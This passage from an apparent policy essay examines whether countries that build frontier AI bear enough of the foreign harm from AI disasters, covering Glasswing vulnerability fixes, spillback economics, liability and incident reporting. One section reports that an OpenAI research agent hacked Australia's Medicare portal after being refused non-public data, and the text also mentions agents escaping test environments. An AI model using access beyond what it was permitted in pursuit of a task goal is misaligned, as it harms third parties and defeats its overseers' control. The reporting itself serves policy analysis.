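Much of Glasswing's work counts as prevention rather than home protection, because it makes a disaster less likely for everyone. Mythos found flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. The software's maintainers fixed the flaws, and anyone who installs the updates benefits. A hospital in Lagos that runs Linux can become safer this way without using Mythos itself. When JPMorganChase uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own network, however, most of the benefit goes to the bank and its customers.

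The shared benefits could be large. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) reports that Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use, and found 23,019 possible flaws, of which it estimated 6,202 were serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed over 90 percent. For most Glasswing partners, Anthropic estimates that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people, many of whom presumably live in countries without partners.

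If these fixes halved every country's loss from the payments attack, the American exposure ratio would stay at 7.8. But some countries install fixes faster than others. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. Publishing a fix can put those who install it late in more danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

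A shared fix can make everyone safer and still widen the gap. In an invented example, two hospitals, one American and one in a poorer country, each have 100 serious flaws in their systems. Seventy are in shared software that Glasswing partners fix, and 30 are in programs written for that hospital alone. The American hospital installs 90 percent of the fixes and can use Mythos, which helps it remove 20 of the 30 flaws in its own programs. The other hospital installs half of the fixes.

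| | Shared flaws removed | Other flaws removed | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hospital | 63 | 20 | 17 |
| Foreign hospital | 35 | 0 | 65 |
| Foreign hospital with Mythos | 35 | 20 | 45 |
| Foreign hospital that installs fixes as fast as the American one | 63 | 0 | 37 |

Both hospitals started with the same number of flaws and are better off than before, but the foreign one now has almost four times as many flaws as the American one. With these numbers, the foreign hospital would gain more from installing fixes quickly than from using Mythos. The number of flaws is only a rough measure of danger, because an attacker may need just one.

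Giving every hospital access would make it more likely that a criminal gets access too. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced cyber tools, roughly a thousand times the 200 or so organisations in Glasswing by June. If each user had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting a criminal use its access, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be about 2 percent with 200 users and almost 100 percent with 200,000. Anthropic said in June that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

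Restricting access to Mythos also does less good as similar models spread. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Once attackers have comparable tools, keeping Mythos from a foreign hospital weakens the hospital's defences and does little to stop the attackers.

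Giving access to software makers first avoids part of this dilemma, since one company's engineers can fix code that people use in dozens of countries. Many of the organisations that joined in June are software makers. Their customers still have to install the fixes. Chatham House suggests that countries outside the two AI superpowers should set up cross-border rapid response teams. They could build on an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Such teams would not need access to Mythos to help a hospital install its updates.

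## How much of the harm abroad returns to the country that built the AI?

A country that escapes a disaster can still be hurt by the damage elsewhere. Its factories may run short of foreign parts, its exporters may lose customers, and foreign governments may fine its companies. Spillback is harm that begins abroad and returns to the country that built the AI through trade, finance, travel, law or diplomacy. It gives a regulator who counts only domestic losses some reason to prevent foreign ones. But good protection at home weakens that regulator's reason to prevent disasters, and the best estimates suggest that too little harm returns to the United States to make up the difference.

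### How much would have to come back

A country's effective loss is its direct loss plus the fraction of foreign losses that comes back to it:

effective loss = direct loss + *s* × foreign loss

Suppose an AI-enabled pandemic kills 50 million people, 500,000 of them American. The United States suffers 1 percent of the deaths, compared with 4 percent in an extinction. For its stake in the pandemic to be proportionally as large, its effective loss would have to equal 4 percent of the deaths, or 2 million. Spillback from the 49.5 million deaths abroad would have to add the equivalent of 1.5 million American deaths, so *s*, the fraction of harm abroad that returns to the United States, would have to be about 3 percent.

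That is harder to reach than it sounds, because deaths abroad seldom cause deaths in America. The virus might return as a new variant, but most of the harm that came back would be financial. At $14.2 million per life, 1.5 million lives are worth about $21 trillion, so each foreign death would have to cost Americans about $430,000. That $21 trillion is more than the estimated $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States, including the deaths there.

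Even then, the United States would tolerate 10 times as much risk as the world should, the same ratio as for extinction. If Americans get 40 percent of the gains, *s* would have to be 39 percent to close the gap completely. Spillback would then be worth about $277 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output.

The threshold is higher if regulators value lives in proportion to national income. The United States then suffers 8 percent of the pandemic's harm, compared with 26 percent in an extinction. For the two shares to be equal, *s* would have to be about 20 percent if spillback only moves losses between countries, as compensation does. If spillback adds to the world's total losses, as lost trade does, the threshold rises to about 26 percent.

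### What rich countries lose when others have no vaccine

The most detailed estimates of spillback come from *The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations*, a 2021 study of COVID-19 vaccines. Çakmaklı, Demiralp and colleagues estimated what rich countries would lose that year if they vaccinated their own people and left much of the world unprotected. Their best-known finding is that advanced economies could bear up to 49 percent of the global cost even if they vaccinated everyone at home.

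The model first simulates the spread of infections in 65 countries. Sick people cannot work, and the disease spreads fastest in industries where people work close together. In some versions, a country shuts all but its essential industries for two weeks whenever severe cases outnumber its intensive care beds. People also spend less when infections are high.

They then used trade data for 35 industries to trace the effects abroad. American builders use Brazilian steel, for example, so they have less to work with when Brazilian steelworkers fall ill. American exporters also sell less to countries where people have cut their spending.

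In the model, a vaccinated country has no outbreak of its own, so if rich countries vaccinate everyone immediately, all their remaining losses are spillback. The table shows the 2021 results.

| Vaccination in rich countries | Conditions elsewhere | Rich countries' loss | Other countries' loss | Rich countries' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone immediately | No vaccines or lockdowns | $0.5–1.6 trillion | $2.4–2.7 trillion | 17–37% |
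| Everyone immediately | No vaccines, but lockdowns | $0.2–2.6 trillion | $1.3–3.6 trillion | 14–42% |
| Everyone within four months | Half of people vaccinated within a year, with lockdowns | $0.4–1.9 trillion | $1.4–1.9 trillion | 22–49% |

The 49 percent figure comes from the bottom row, where rich countries take four months to vaccinate their people. Part of their loss comes from their own outbreaks during those months, and that part is not spillback. With immediate vaccination, the highest share is 42 percent.

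The upper figures also depend on how easily firms can replace missing supplies. The lowest figure in each row counts only lost exports. The highest figure assumes that a carmaker short of steel cannot use steel meant for another industry, and that the scarcest input limits production. A factory with 95 percent of its workers but 70 percent of its steel would make only 70 percent of its usual output. The "advanced" group also includes China and Russia, because they had vaccines.

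In a 2024 revision, Çakmaklı and colleagues let prices adjust and allowed firms to replace some of their suppliers. If rich countries vaccinate immediately, they now bear between 7 and 26 percent of the world's loss, and 15 percent under the researchers' preferred assumptions. Their share reaches 38 to 49 percent only if they take four months to vaccinate. Even those higher shares are a poor measure of spillback, because ending all international trade in that scenario would increase rich countries' losses from 0.52 to 0.71 percent of output.

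A 15 percent share means that rich countries together lose about $17.50 for every $100 lost elsewhere. In one of the 2021 scenarios, Americans bore $438 billion of the rich countries' $1.6 trillion loss, or about 28 percent. If that proportion still holds, *s* for the United States is about 5 percent, far below the 26 percent threshold. In the worst 2021 case, Americans lose $744 billion and unvaccinated countries lose $3.6 trillion, so *s* is 21 percent. These fractions leave out the value of the lives lost abroad, so the true fractions are lower.

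The $744 billion loss in the same worst case is also too small when regulators count lives equally. Roughly 8.8 million of the world's excess deaths in 2021 occurred outside high-income countries, so the loss comes to about $85,000 per death, a fifth of the $430,000 needed in the earlier example.

Spillback can still justify some help for other countries. Çakmaklı and colleagues estimate that rich countries could have cut their own losses by 70 percent by sending abroad spare doses equal to half their population, while still vaccinating everyone at home. They put the return on vaccinating the world at 178 percent, based on losses of $338 billion and a cost of $190 billion. But their preferred estimate of rich countries' loss, 0.23 percent of output, comes to less than $160 billion. On that estimate, it makes sense for rich countries to give away spare doses, but paying for everyone's vaccines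 would cost them more than they get back.

The model fits what happened in rich countries fairly well, but not elsewhere. Many poorer countries recovered faster than it predicted, partly because they vaccinated more people than it assumed and their governments supported the economy. A deadlier pandemic could cause more spillback. Rich countries do relatively well in the model because they have many suppliers, which would help less if most of those suppliers closed at once. Financial contagion could add to the loss.

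### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

Foreign governments can also use law and diplomacy to penalize companies in the country that built the AI. Australia had an early chance to do so after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct how an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

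| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
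| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The agent could run instructions on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information. But the flaw was still there in September, so other attackers could have used it during the 12 weeks before OpenAI sent its warning.

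Some of the delay was Australia's fault. OpenAI had written to an address for security tips from the public, and the agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email. Senior cybersecurity officials and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Hollingworth also reports that the breach may have affected three other government systems. Australian agencies had to do more work because of an American company's mistake, as the government ordered departments to review their outdated computers urgently (CNA, 2026, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*).

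In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. A government review also suggested making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm.

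Albanese said the breach had only minor direct effects, but that similar incidents elsewhere could be more serious. The political response was therefore much larger than the damage alone would explain. It is less clear how much the breach hurt OpenAI. When a reporter asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

The European Union may impose costs sooner. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies have disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked outside systems. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict sales of a general-purpose AI model in the EU and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. Some lawyers argue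 that the law exempts research, which could protect companies from penalties over models they were only testing.

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. That might be a heavy penalty for hacking one website, but it would be tiny compared with the harm from a pandemic. The limit depends on revenue, so it stays the same however many people the company harms.

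### Why foreign victims rarely collect

If courts could make AI companies pay for all the harm they did abroad, the companies' owners would bear the foreign losses, and the companies would have a strong reason to prevent them. In practice, victims have to find a court that will hear the case and can enforce its judgment, prove who caused the harm, and hope that the defendant can pay.

Suing a foreign government is especially hard, because governments are usually immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts. In March 2025 a US federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. An appeals court had already thrown out Missouri's claims that China was responsible for the outbreak itself. China took no part in the case and rejected the judgment.

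Companies have no such immunity, but their foreign victims may still struggle to use the courts of the company's home country. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. An American company, Union Carbide, owned just over half of the firm that ran the plant. An American judge sent the case to India, where the government sought more than $3 billion and settled in 1989 for $470 million.

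AI can make it harder to work out who is responsible for a harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot from an American company's freely available model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, victims have a fairly clear claim against the local firm, but the law has not settled whether the American company is also liable. Tran adds that countries differ in their compensation standards and in how well their courts work.

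Victims may also lack the evidence they need. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records of billions of its own training and test runs, which an outside victim could not have done. Someone who caught an engineered disease would face an even harder task, because they would have to show that an AI model gave the attacker help unavailable elsewhere.

Even victims who win in court cannot collect more than the company has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

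These obstacles compound. Suppose the company causes $10 trillion of damage abroad. If victims have a 30 percent chance of finding a court that can enforce a judgment, and then a 30 percent chance of proving their case, the expected payment is $900 billion. That is 9 percent of the damage, and some of the shareholders who bear it may be foreigners.

### Chernobyl and the limits of nuclear liability

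Nuclear treaties remove some of these obstacles. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for an accident even if it did nothing wrong. Victims do not have to find out which supplier made a faulty part, and the operator must have insurance or other funds to pay them. Under both treaties, the courts of the country where the accident happened normally hear the claims.

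In return, countries can limit how much the operator has to pay. Since 2022, the Paris Convention and a supplementary treaty have together made up to €1.5 billion available per accident. The operator pays at least the first €700 million, and governments cover the rest. These rules make it much easier for victims to get some money, but they do not require the operator or its government to bear the full cost of a major accident.

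The reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 left more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe with significant radioactive contamination. About 30 percent of that area was outside what are now Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from almost 10,000 farms and did not lift the last restrictions until 2012. The Soviet Union, which had joined neither of the main international conventions on nuclear liability, paid no compensation to foreign countries.

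Belarus had no nuclear power plant, but wind carried much of the fallout from Chernobyl there. The Belarusian government has estimated the country's losses over 30 years at $235 billion. The €1.5 billion now available under the Paris system for nuclear liability would cover less than 1 percent of that. Belarus was part of the Soviet Union in 1986, so a regulator in Moscow would have counted its losses as domestic, and they became foreign only when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

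Governments sometimes pay more when the victims are their own citizens. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's government supported the plant's operator so that it could pay far more in claims than it could have afforded alone. Nearly all the claimants were in Japan. The government of a country that built a harmful AI would face less pressure from voters to support the company responsible if all the victims were foreigners.

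After Chernobyl, countries made faster progress on warnings than on compensation. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation two days after the explosion, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Five months later, countries adopted a convention requiring governments to warn other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them. Australia waited 12 weeks for OpenAI's warning. An AI treaty could require faster notice, but it would rely heavily on companies to detect and honestly report incidents, because other countries may see no sign of a hacked server.

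Copying nuclear insurance would be more controversial. Governments helped insure nuclear plants partly because they wanted the electricity. Tran questions whether taxpayers should cover the risks of private AI companies whose products may not benefit the public as much. A government guarantee could also make a company less careful, because someone else would pay for part of the damage from a disaster.

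### What countries without AI companies can demand

A country without a leading AI company can still decide who may sell AI there. Suppose a company has $50 billion in annual revenue, 1 percent of it from one country. If complying with that country's safety rules would cost $2 billion a year, the company would do better to leave and lose $500 million in sales. If ten such countries adopted the same rules, the company would lose $5 billion in sales by leaving them all, so it would have a much stronger reason to comply.

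The threat to exclude a company works only if the countries are willing to carry it out. Australia's annual output is about $1.8 trillion. If the company's AI adds 1 percent to that, Australia would lose $18 billion a year by excluding it, 36 times what the company would lose in sales. Each member of a coalition would also be tempted to make its own deal with the company.

Chatham House argues that most governments have already chosen access to AI over regulating it. Developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology, and many care more about getting computing power and data than about writing their own rules. Richer countries without leading AI companies fear that strict rules would leave them behind. Few countries have copied the EU's approach, and some that might have copied it have instead sought agreements with the United States or China.

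The American government could also retaliate by cutting off access to American AI, a power it showed in its June order to Anthropic. Even the EU, with its large market, had to negotiate for weeks over Mythos.

Competition between AI companies reduces this dependence. If a rival's model offered Australia 90% of the benefit, excluding the first company would cost $1.8 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The rival's model could be a Chinese one that anyone can download. But a government that switched to a model with weaker safeguards could be in more danger, and no safety rule can stop people from using a model they have already downloaded.

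Some countries can also bargain over land and electricity. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach brought closer scrutiny of plans to build data centres in Australia. A government could make safety commitments a condition of approving such plans. It would have the most influence over companies that were short of computing power and had few other places to build.

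A duty to report incidents is probably the easiest demand to win, because it costs companies little and does not stop them from selling their products. It would also protect countries that have no power to punish a company. If OpenAI had warned Australia as soon as its security team recorded the breach, and the warning had reached someone ready to act on it, Services Australia could have started fixing the flaw at least four weeks earlier.

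Insurance would help countries recover, but would not by itself give the countries that build AI a reason to prevent disasters. Caribbean countries already share a fund that pays members soon after a hurricane or earthquake. It paid Haiti about $8 million after the 2010 earthquake, which did roughly $8 billion of damage. A similar fund for AI disasters would be harder to run because a single attack could harm every member at once. If the members paid all the premiums, the fund would only spread the loss among potential victims. Making AI companies contribute would return some of the cost to the countries that built the AI, but the members would need bargaining power to make the companies pay.

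Chatham House expects rapid progress on binding international rules only after a crisis, as happened with nuclear safety after Chernobyl. It thinks countries with proposals ready would then have the most influence. But if a disaster did little damage in the United States or China, the greatest pressure for new rules would come from countries with the least control over AI companies.
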